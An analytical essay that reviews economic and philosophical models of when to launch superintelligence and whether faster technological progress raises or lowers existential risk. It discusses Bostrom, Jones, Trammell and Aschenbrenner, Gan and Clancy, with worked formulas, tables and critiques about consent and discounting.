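Many people would object to humanity being replaced even if they knew that its successors would be happier. Tyler Cowen once asked the philosopher Peter Singer to imagine that aliens were coming who might wipe out humanity and who could be happier on Earth than people are. Cowen said he knew no utilitarian who would fight on the aliens' side, and Singer replied that he would.

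In the discussion of MacAskill's post, one reader found the exchange chilling and compared it to the idea that settlers could rightly drive out Native Americans because the land would then support more people. Another defended Singer because they thought he was saying which side he would take in a war that was already inevitable, not that anyone should start one.

The defense doesn't help a company that is deciding whether to build a dangerous AI, because the company hasn't started and can still wait. If killing people is wrong even when others would make better use of their place, then risking everyone's life without their consent is wrong for the same reason, whatever the successors would be like. This objection doesn't depend on counting Bostrom's trillions of future lives, and it leaves open how small a risk must be before people may impose it on one another for the sake of new medicines.

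## How much risk is worth taking if only people alive today count?

As Bostrom recognized in *Astronomical Waste* in 2003, speed matters more on a person-affecting view. Advanced technology might let people alive today live for a very long time, if it arrives before they die. They still have reason to avoid extinction, which would kill them all, but they also have reason to develop the technology quickly.

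Bostrom (2026) returned to the question 23 years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which asks when people alive today should want developers to launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, if it might cure aging but might also kill everyone. He compares the choice to risky surgery for severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will. Never launching isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day.

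### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom's simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence, people would live another 40 years on average, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that with superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 / 0.0007).

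Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40 / 1,400 ≈ 97%

If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40 / 60, or 33 percent. If each later year were twice as good as a present one, this threshold would rise to 66.7 percent and the earlier one to 98.6 percent.

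The same formula allows large risks even for modest gains in lifespan. It implies that people should accept a 10 percent chance that everyone dies in return for about four and a half more years of life each, and a 1 percent chance in return for five months. The formula gives these results because it counts only average years lived and treats the death of everyone as no worse than the same number of separate deaths.

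In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. He also denied that the model makes a 97 percent risk "acceptable". The model, he said, leaves out who gains and the possibility that extra years become less valuable as lives get longer.

### Waiting for a safer launch

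Developers don't have to choose between now and never. They could wait while researchers make the AI safer, although people would go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom's second model looks for the best time to launch, using four quantities:

- p is the risk that launching today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1 / 40 or 2.5 percent.
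- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1 / 1,400.

Waiting a year lowers the risk by about r × p. It also means that a share m₀ of the population dies, and those people lose the 1 − p chance they had of a very long life. The year of ordinary life that people enjoy while waiting is worth m₁ on the same scale. It is therefore better to wait as long as

r × p > m₀(1 − p) − m₁

which means waiting until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

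Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and 80 percent of them would have benefited from an immediate launch, so about 2 percent of people lose that benefit because of the wait. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best wait is only eight months.

The table shows the best waiting time for several combinations. The last column, calculated from the formula, shows the level of risk at which people should stop waiting.

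| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today | Risk at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 31.4 years | 69% |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |

(The paper prints 14.3 years instead of 31.4, an error that a reader found by rerunning the model.)

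An early launch makes sense when safety research is either very slow or very fast. If the risk today is 20 percent and research lowers it by only 1 percent a year, people shouldn't wait at all, because many would die during the wait for a small gain in safety. If research lowers it by 90 percent a year, they should wait, but most of the risk is gone after 16 months. People should wait longest when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

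These waits are far shorter than those an impersonal view can justify. In the earlier example of a billion-year future, a gain of one percentage point in safety made up for ten million years of delay. In this model, when the risk is 20 percent, the same gain makes up for about six months.

The trade-off that Bostrom describes is real, but the six-month figure is too low because his model assumes that too many people will die soon. If everyone faced the same 2.5 percent risk of death each year, about 200 million people would die in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of the world's population. Most people with 40 years left are very unlikely to die next year, so they lose much less from a short delay than the model implies. With the actual death rate, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth more than a year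 and a half of delay. In the example where a 20 percent risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grows from eight months to roughly ten years, even allowing for a rising death rate as today's population ages.

### Impatience and very long lives

In the models so far, a year of life in the 33rd century is worth as much as next year. With a pure time preference of 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years at today's value, while the present 40 years are worth about 18. Launching now is better than never launching only if the risk is below 44 percent, less than half of the original threshold.

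Discounting therefore usually favors waiting. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, discounting changes the best policy from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. But if life after the launch would be twice as good as life today, the best policy is again to launch immediately, because an impatient person also dislikes waiting for a better life.

Making that future life even better has a limited effect on how long people should wait. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, people who discount at 3 percent should still wait about three and a half years, because they would badly want to survive to enjoy it.

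People may also value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Bostrom notes that few people would flip a coin to decide whether to double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. He represents this with a curvature parameter, which sets how quickly extra years lose value. At zero, a life twice as long is twice as good. His main estimate, 0.26, comes from studies in health economics and makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. A life 35 times as long is then about 14 times as valuable. Without discounting, that lowers the 97 percent threshold only to 93 percent.

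If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait before launch is 8.4 years with this curvature, 3 percent discounting and a doubled quality of life. Without the curvature, it is 6.7 years. After the 8.4-year wait, developers would launch with a 20.6 percent chance of killing everyone.

This curvature probably understates most people's caution. Without discounting, someone with these preferences would refuse the coin flip but accept a 39 percent chance of dying today in return for doubling their remaining years. Surveys that ask patients to compare lifespans may be a poor guide to how people would feel about a gamble like that.

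### A short pause near the end

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system they could launch, since they could then test the real system and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, that point is five years away and risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. It then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months and 25 percent a year for the following year, before progress slows again. The best pause after the system is ready lasts 16 months if the risk today is 50 percent, and about nine months if it is 20 percent.

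If people could also speed up development, the best choice in the same model would be to build the system at once and then pause for 16 months, even with a 20 percent risk. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends on safety research progressing much faster once the system exists, and he assumes the size of that speedup rather than measuring it. If the speedup is small, there is less reason to hurry to build the system.

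### If AI brings wealth instead of long life

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk faster growth could justify. He imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but might cause extinction in any year it runs. The planner is a utilitarian, so the calculation isn't strictly person-affecting, but in the simplest version the number of people cancels out, as it did in Bostrom's 2003 argument.

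The result depends mainly on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Jones represents this with another curvature parameter, which applies to spending rather than years of life. A curvature of one gives logarithmic utility, the view of wellbeing mentioned earlier, in which a 10 percent rise in spending does equal good at any income. An extra dollar is then worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. At a curvature of three, it is worth an eighth as much.

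Suppose AI raises spending by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. Let a year of life today be worth 6 units, on a scale where a 10 percent rise in spending from today's level adds about 0.1 units. In the first year, the expected loss from extinction is 1 percent of 6 units, or 0.06, which is less than the gain of 0.1, so running the AI that year is worthwhile.

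With logarithmic utility, each year of growth adds 0.1 units to the value of a year of life. As life improves, people have more to lose from the 1 percent annual risk of extinction. The planner stops after 40 years, when a year of life is worth 10 units and a 1 percent risk of losing it cancels the 0.1 units gained from another year of growth. By then people spend about 55 times as much as at the start, and the accumulated risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about a third.

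With a curvature of three, the benefit of growth shrinks quickly. After less than two and a half years, spending has risen by 27 percent, and another year of growth would add only about 0.06 units. That no longer makes up for the risk, so the planner stops with an accumulated risk of about 2 percent. People who disagree only about how much extra wealth improves a rich person's life can therefore reach very different conclusions about how much risk to accept.

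Jones finds that if AI also halves mortality, the tolerable risk returns to about 25 percent, even with strongly diminishing returns to wealth. Extra wealth may be of little use to someone already rich, but they can still want another decade of life. A simplified calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose people face a 1 percent chance of death each year and discount the future by another 1 percent a year. Their expected remaining life is worth 1 / 0.02, or 50 discounted years. Halving mortality raises this to 1 / 0.015, or about 67 years, which justifies a risk of 1 − 50 / 67, or about 25 percent.

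Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion by comparing several futures in which AI takes over the main economic decisions. In the best one, an AI that shares human goals runs a fully automated economy. Growth could then approach the rate at which computing power accumulates, which they put at 20 to 30 percent a year. In the bad ones, the AI's goals conflict with human ones, and it may cause extinction immediately, or much later, after it gains a new ability or learns something new.

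They find that a planner with a realistic aversion to risk would pay a great deal to prevent extinction, and might prefer not to develop such an AI at all if some risk of extinction remained. This preference reverses only if utility is unbounded, meaning that wealth can improve life without limit, as it can with a curvature of one. With a curvature of two, infinite wealth would raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7 in the units used above, so no amount of money could justify a one-off extinction risk above 1 in 7.

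It seems reasonable to assume a ceiling on how much wealth can improve a person's life, since it is hard to see how a trillionaire's life could be a thousand times better than a billionaire's. A ceiling on the value of extra healthy years is less convincing. The case for accepting large risks for the sake of people alive today therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth.

### What Bostrom leaves out

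Bostrom limits his paper to people alive today and to considerations that most educated people would find ordinary. He leaves out future generations, conscious computer programs and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He had also planned to analyze the best timing from an impersonal view, but put that off for future work that he says "might never get done".

He writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody can simply choose a launch date, and an attempt to delay one could backfire, for instance by pushing research into secret or military projects or by becoming a permanent ban. He also notes that a launch that went wrong might not kill everyone.

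In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the restriction to existing people in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "a kind of deniability clause". He argues that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, and fears that powerful people will treat the paper as a guide to policy. Some readers made the same complaint about the paper's abstract and conclusion, which present the surgery analogy as simply correct rather than correct on one moral view.

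Bostrom replied to those readers that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, or one of several ethical theories given votes in a "moral parliament", so its implications are worth working out. That is a good reason to do the calculations, but not to state their conclusions without saying that they assume the person-affecting view.

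### Who has to agree to the operation?

Patients normally decide for themselves whether to have surgery, but a company that launches a superintelligence decides for everyone. Haggstrom thinks requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

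Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, raised a similar objection in the discussion. Bostrom answered that a patient may have the final say and still want someone to analyze the trade-offs, and that the same analysis is useful whoever ought to decide about AI. He added that the decision will probably be made through processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so the practical question is how different people might want to influence them. His reply answers the charge that the analysis ignores consent, but it also means that nobody is entitled to launch just because the analysis favors it.

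Consent would be hard to get because people have different amounts to gain. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. By the simple formula, someone with eight years left should accept a risk of up to 71 percent, while a child with 70 years left should accept no more than 22 percent. Bostrom recognizes this conflict and says people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch. He thinks policymakers should probably launch sooner if they give extra weight to the worst off, as they should under many moral theories.

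Bostrom considers an opposing "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. The young would then have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the old would have little to gain from longer life. He rejects this view because people who expect little from their eighties are usually thinking of illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to remove. He also cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of their next year they would trade for excellent health. Over two-thirds of them would trade no more than a month.

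All this assumes that everyone would get the treatment. One reader suggested that only about 3,000 billionaires might live for 1,400 years, which would raise average life expectancy by only a few hours. If 1 percent of people got it instead, the average would rise from 40 to 53.6 years, and the simple formula would allow a 25 percent risk of killing everyone. Because the formula uses only the average, it doesn't account for whether that risk is fair to the other 99 percent, who would bear it and gain nothing.

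Another reader compared two launches that give people the same number of years on average. The first has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone and a 3 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. The second is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years. The second sounds monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should consider the first even worse, because the second leaves survivors who could have children.

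Bostrom replied that killing a random group of people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the results are equally good. He also pointed out that the second option leaves people with very unequal lives, which some would count against it. Both distinctions are fair, but they are reasons to doubt that we should maximize average lifespan, and they don't make the first option attractive.

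### What living people want

People alive today also care about things other than how long they live, including one another. A grandmother might want a later launch than would be best for her, for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier launch for her sake. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

Haggstrom objects that the model counts only people who already exist, while he also cares about later generations. He suspects that most ordinary people would not accept even a 1 percent risk of everyone dying in return for living to 1,000, and would think the question was mad. A defender of the model could answer that people are confused about what is good for them. Haggstrom considers that answer paternalistic, and he isn't willing to be paternalistic when everyone's lives are at stake.

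In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that if every earlier generation had counted only people then alive, each would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. He said they spend far more on amenities for the living than on nuclear waste or climate change, and often leave their debts to later generations.

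Habryka granted that governments care less about future people, but said that this is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out. He imagined everyone alive becoming infertile but otherwise living out their lives happily, and thought almost any politician would call that a catastrophe. This seems right, and it is a problem for Bostrom's model even if only existing people count. If people alive today deeply want humanity to continue, extinction is a loss to them that the model leaves out.

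Even a modest concern for the future makes the wait before launch much longer. One reader supposed that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the wait then grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls only from 1,120 to 1,008 years, while the risk at launch drops from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

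Again, that figure is an average, and the harm would not be spread evenly. On the model's assumptions, about a quarter of the people alive today would die during those 11 years. The true share would be closer to a tenth, since the model overstates deaths in the near future, but that is still many hundreds of millions of people. Those who care about later generations would be asking the old and the sick to bear most of the harm.

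### If the medicine doesn't arrive

Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could stop aging, but the simple formula is surprisingly insensitive to this doubt. If a successful launch has only a 10 percent chance of extending lives to 1,400 years and otherwise leaves lifespans unchanged, life expectancy after success is 176 years and the threshold is still 77 percent. At a 1 percent chance, the threshold is 25 percent. But these results rely on small chances of an enormous benefit, so anyone who rejects such reasoning about a vast future population should reject it here too.

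Medicine might also find ways to slow aging without superintelligence. People could then wait much longer, because fewer would die in the meantime. Bostrom tests this by supposing that mortality falls to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as developers have a system they could launch. If such a system existed today with a 50 percent risk, this lower mortality would lengthen the best pause from 16 months to more than six years. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3 percent, the best pause would be nearly 15 years.

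A reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely anti-aging medicine is over the next few decades. Others asked about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would be a good reason to launch AI later. But he said that progress on aging had been slow, and that very few people sign up for cryonics, even though existing methods may already preserve people well enough. He also said that if people somehow became safe individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favor developing AI much more slowly and carefully.

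Instead of an early launch, someone who wants to save people alive today can therefore support research on aging, including research that uses AI systems too limited to threaten everyone. This would help the patients who might otherwise die during a delay, so the delay would do less harm.

Bostrom's models also treat death as the worst possible outcome. One reader thought that an AI might instead leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controls it. Bostrom's analogy of a patient facing an operation doesn't cover this case, because a failed operation won't leave the patient worse off than dead. If a failed launch gave everyone 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the threshold for acceptable risk would fall from 97 percent to just under 49 percent.

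## Can faster progress itself lower existential risk?

Bostrom and Jones ask how much extra danger people should accept for faster progress, a question that makes sense only if faster progress is more dangerous. The economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that it often isn't. They find that once any dangerous technology exists, the growth rate that minimizes existential risk is typically above zero and may well be high. Up to that rate, faster progress makes people richer and safer. An earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), has the fullest mathematics and grew out of a draft that Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2019 and 2020.

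The argument depends on Bostrom's distinction between state risk, which builds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, and transition risk, which people face once with each new technology.

A reader of the first draft, Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, compared the problem to choosing whether to walk or run a fixed distance in the rain. Running keeps people drier because they spend less time in the rain. If the drops hung motionless, a runner would hit as many as a walker. State risk is like falling rain, and transition risk, in the simplest case, is like the motionless drops.

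### Passing through danger quickly

Suppose that all risk is state risk, and that the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard rate at that level. Cumulative risk, X, is the hazard rate added up over all future time, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X). Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up the risk by level of technology instead of by date:

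X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ [δ(A) / speed at A] dA

Speed here means how much technology advances per year. The risk from each level of technology is its hazard rate divided by the speed at which humanity passes through it, so doubling the speed at every level halves the cumulative risk.

Suppose a dangerous stretch of development lasts 30 years, with a hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year, and the danger then disappears. The cumulative hazard is 0.15, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.15), or about 14 percent. If people get through the same stretch in 15 years at the same hazard rate, the chance is about 7 percent.

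Going faster can still look reckless at the time. Suppose 20 calmer years, at 0.1 percent risk a year, come before the dangerous stretch. At double speed the dangerous stretch begins after ten years, so people in year 15 face five times the risk they otherwise would. Yet the total chance of catastrophe falls from about 16 percent to 8 percent. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that, contrary to a common view, someone who cares about humanity's long-term survival has reason to speed technology up, while someone who cares mainly about the next few years may have reason to slow it down.

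This argument requires the danger to fall eventually. If the hazard rate never heads towards zero, catastrophe is certain in the end, and a temporary burst of progress can make it come sooner. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year for the next century and 0.5 percent a year after that. Humanity can expect to last about 276 more years. If faster progress shortens the calmer period to 50 years, still at 0.1 percent a year, humanity can expect to last only about 239. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten humanity's expected lifespan when survival is impossible, but their main results concern the chance of surviving forever.

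A lasting speed-up can also make long-term survival possible where it wasn't before. If the hazard rate is inversely proportional to the level of technology, and technology advances by the same amount every year, cumulative risk grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. If technology instead grows with the square of time, cumulative risk is finite, which leaves some chance of surviving indefinitely.

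### Why standing still isn't safe

If technology stops advancing and nothing else changes, the hazard rate stays constant. Even at the Stern Review's 0.1 percent a year, humanity would almost certainly die out within 10,000 years. Losing technology wouldn't help for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to its condition in 1924. People might be safer at first, but they would have to go through the past century's nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialization again. If the century were repeated enough times, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

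Some readers of the first draft thought the hazard rate would drop close to zero if people stopped inventing things. Trammell replied that Ord's high estimate for this century mostly reflects technologies Ord expects later in the century, so it is weak evidence about the danger from what already exists. He supposed, for illustration, that the current rate is 1 percent per century. He guessed that most of this comes from existing nuclear stockpiles, climate instability and the like, so stopping growth might lower it only to 0.8 percent.

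Those numbers also show why stopping can look attractive. At 0.8 percent per century, a society that stopped forever would take about 2,300 years to accumulate a 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe, which is Ord's estimate for the next hundred years alone. In the discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, one participant objected that if the present risk is low and a very high peak in risk lies ahead, stagnation might be better than going through that peak.

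Stopping technological progress could well be safer for someone who looks only a few centuries ahead. Over a million years, however, permanent stagnation is almost certain to be fatal, while a society that gets past the peak in risk might become safe. A temporary stop makes sense only if people use the time to lower that peak. Otherwise it is worse than continuing, because it adds centuries of state risk before they face the same peak.

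### Why the danger might fall as people get richer

The arithmetic gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner get a reason from economics. They suppose that A is the most that society could consume, and that society actually consumes a share x of it. It gives up the rest for safety, by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky products. The hazard rate is

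δ = k × A^α × x^β

where k, α and β are positive constants. At a fixed x, better technology means more danger. But β is larger than α, so a society that kept its consumption constant and put every gain from growth into safety would become safer.

A planner chooses how much consumption to give up for safety at each moment, to maximize people's discounted wellbeing. While people are poor, more consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the risk rises. As they get richer, another dollar matters less and their lives are worth more to them. At some point the planner starts to give up consumption for safety, and the risk begins to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve". The name comes from a pattern that economists have proposed for pollution, which gets worse as countries industrialize and better once they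 can afford to clean up.

Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on the curvature of utility, the same parameter that determined how long Jones's planner would run a dangerous AI. If curvature is above one, the hazard rate eventually falls exponentially, and humanity has some chance of surviving forever. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain in the long run, even under the planner's best policy. The planner has to keep the value of 1 percent more consumption equal to the harm from the extra danger it brings. When curvature is above one, that value shrinks as people get richer while the value of the future levels off, so the hazard rate must shrink too.

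Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this with a curvature of 1.5, 2 percent growth and a 2 percent discount rate. They date the start to 1949, when war between nuclear superpowers first became possible, and set today's hazard rate at 0.1 percent a year. The hazard rate peaks around 2050, and the chance of surviving from today onward is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year advance would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

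The simulated world takes centuries to become safe. The model's equations imply that less than a tenth of the remaining cumulative risk falls in the 25 years before the peak. The rest is spread over later centuries, because the hazard rate declines by only 0.4 percent a year in the long run. The share of output that people consume also falls by about 1.2 percent a year, halving roughly every 58 years, until nearly all output goes to safety. Consumption itself still grows by 0.8 percent a year, but it is hard to picture any electorate agreeing to devote so much of its output to safety.

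Under good policy, the prospect of growth also leads the planner to protect people more strictly today, because those who expect to be much richer in 30 years have more to lose. This doesn't require special concern for distant generations, since the planner discounts future wellbeing at 2 percent a year, which gives wellbeing a century from now only about a seventh of its present weight.

### What critics of the first draft objected to

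In the 2020 draft's model, society divided its workers and scientists between consumption and safety, and risk grew as it produced more consumption goods. Aschenbrenner already found that risk would rise and then fall, but also that catastrophe might be unavoidable if danger grew fast enough with the size of the economy. According to the Global Priorities Institute, Thorstad objected that the growth of technology, rather than consumption, plausibly drives the most worrying risks. If so, the draft gave little reason to expect those risks to fall.

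Alex Holness-Tofts, who helped with the research, defended the original choice in *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, arguing that knowing how to make a nuclear weapon does no damage until somebody builds one. That argument is fair for weapons that need factories, but weaker for a virus that a small group could make from published instructions.

The 2024 version makes the hazard rate depend directly on the level of technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in a footnote that they believe this answers Thorstad. The change meets his objection as stated, but it still relies on β being larger than α, which means society can always reduce risk by spending on safety without becoming poorer. They recognize that if this is false, the only way to avoid catastrophe is for consumption to fall towards zero, which they regard as another way of destroying civilization.

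Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected that the draft assumed a single planner acting for the whole world, when rivalry between states drives much of the danger. Safety benefits everyone, so each country has an incentive to leave it to others. Under the 2024 version's equations, governments that counted only a tenth of the benefit of safety would tolerate a hazard rate about six times as high once they had begun to act, holding the value of the future fixed.

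Underspending of this kind would make the world more dangerous at every level of wealth, but it wouldn't by itself reverse the argument for growth. If governments always count only a tenth of the benefit, they still buy more safety as they get richer, so getting rich sooner helps. Rivalry would reverse the argument if it stopped governments from responding to wealth at all, or if faster progress made the rivalry worse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that present policy is far from optimal, and accept that bad policy could cancel or overturn their own result, but say the failure would have to be severe and lasting.

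Ben Snodin reviewed the 2020 model in *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*. He thought some common objections to the model were weak and some less common ones were strong, and concluded that readers shouldn't change their views much because of the model. The later versions deserve more weight because they answer Thorstad and address transition risk directly, but nobody has measured α or β for a real technology.

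### When protection takes calendar time

The result also requires everything that affects risk to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it doesn't. The hazard rate is A × x, and x now stands for a set of protective policies and tools that improve with the calendar, whatever happens to technology:

x = 1 / (1 + t)²

Suppose technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, with t in years. The hazard rate is then (1 + t)^(−1.5), cumulative risk is 2, and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or 13.5 percent. If technology instead grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(−0.5), which falls so slowly that cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Even if technology on the first path only jumped ahead once, by one year, the chance of survival would fall from 13.5 to about 10 percent.

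Some real protection probably works like this. Governments may need decades to learn to trust each other's inspectors, and a new treaty may have to wait for a generation of leaders to retire. Two similar arguments about AI came up in the discussion of the first draft. Wei Dai had argued that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort, so slower growth gives work on safe AI more time to catch up. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that work on unsafe AI is easier to split into parts that researchers can do at the same time than work on safe AI is.

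Holness-Tofts answered that slower growth helps only if growth speeds up work on AI capabilities more than work on AI safety, and doubted that it does. Wealthy donors provide much of the money for AI safety, so growth may speed up that work too. But even if growth funds more safety researchers, they can't finish a five-year study in one year.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction between state and transition risk to a leading AI company and concludes that delay alone increases risk. Slowing down spreads the same capability gains over more months, which adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. A pause stops transition risk while it lasts, but existing models still pose state risk.

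Gan finds a very different result if the company uses the delay for safety research. In a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, going at full speed from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the same path up to a year late, the risk falls to 8 percent, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than in the central case. Available computing power keeps growing during the delay, so the company can later follow that path with a smaller share of it and use the rest for more safety research. These figures depend on guesses about how fast safety research works, which Gan calls the model's central unknown.

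### When speed itself is dangerous

If all existential risk is transition risk, and each discovery is equally dangerous at any speed, faster progress doesn't change the total risk. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that might contain a black ball, an invention that destroys humanity. Drawing faster brings the black ball sooner but doesn't make humanity more likely to draw it eventually.

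Haste can also make each discovery more dangerous. Engineers who have to test five new systems at once may test each one badly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by letting the hazard rate rise with speed raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is one, speed doesn't change the total risk. Going faster lowers the total risk if ζ is below one and raises it if ζ is above one.

Most technologies probably involve both kinds of risk. Suppose that a stretch of development at normal speed carries a cumulative state risk of 0.15 and a cumulative transition risk of 0.05. Suppose also that ζ is two, so each discovery becomes twice as dangerous if people work twice as fast.

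| Speed compared with normal | State risk | Transition risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.30 | 0.025 | 28% |
| Normal | 0.15 | 0.05 | 18% |
| 1.7 times | 0.09 | 0.085 | 16% |
| 3 times | 0.05 | 0.15 | 18% |
| 5 times | 0.03 | 0.25 | 24% |

The safest speed here is about 1.7 times normal. If state risk were 0.05 and transition risk 0.15 instead, it would be a little under 0.6 times normal. The safest speed is never zero, because a society that stops progressing remains exposed to state risk forever.

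The 2025 version emphasizes this safest speed, whereas the 2024 versions stressed that acceleration typically lowers risk. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, quotes a passage explaining that transition risk can limit the safest growth rate, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". 2PM takes this as proof that slowing down is a mistake and that people can outrun risk. But a positive rate may still be lower than today's, as it is in the example when transition risk is the larger part.

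In this model too, good policy makes faster progress safer. Once society has started spending on safety, acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β / (γ − 1), where γ is the curvature of utility. With the values from the simulation, that limit is five, so acceleration would raise risk only if the danger rose faster than the fifth power of speed. The limit is this high partly because the model assumes that one safety measure protects against every experiment going on at the time. Testing sewage for new viruses works that way, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates the effect.

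### A test case from biology

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, quantifies the question for one danger, engineered pandemics. Advances in biology may soon let small groups design viruses deadlier than any in nature. Clancy compares the world as it is with one where all science stops for a year, delaying both the dangerous period and the benefits of research.

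A simplified version imagines a parent whose child will be born just as the dangerous period begins. A year without science would spare both the child and a future grandchild a year of extra risk, d. But it would also cost the grandchild about 0.125 percent of lifetime wellbeing through lower income and 0.261 percent through worse health. Science is worth having if

2d < 0.125% + 0.261%, so d < 0.19%

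The child gets none of the benefits because they arrive so slowly. Clancy estimates that a discovery takes about 20 years to become useful technology and another 54 to reach the average person, whereas an engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks. In the full models, which also allow for population growth and for the chance that the world changes beyond recognition, the benefits of science equal its harms if an extra 0.13 to 0.15 percent of people die each year during the dangerous period. The higher figure is equivalent to a disaster that kills half of humanity about every 320 years.

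Clancy estimates the actual danger using the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people made, debated and revised forecasts. About half were superforecasters, people with a strong record in short-term forecasting, and the rest were experts, only 14 of whom specialized in biosecurity. Clancy converts each group's median answers into yearly risks.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
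|---|---|---|
| Extra deaths per year, as a share of the population | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Risk of extinction per year | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Value of the long-run future above which a pause is better, in years of present world wellbeing | 19,000 to 91,000 | 95 to 472 |

Both groups' estimates of extra deaths are well below the rate that would cancel the benefits of science, even though the experts' figure is equivalent to the 2021 death toll of Covid-19 every two and a half years. But extinction could cancel those benefits. If the experts are right and the future is worth more than a few centuries of present life, pausing science for a year would be better than continuing it.

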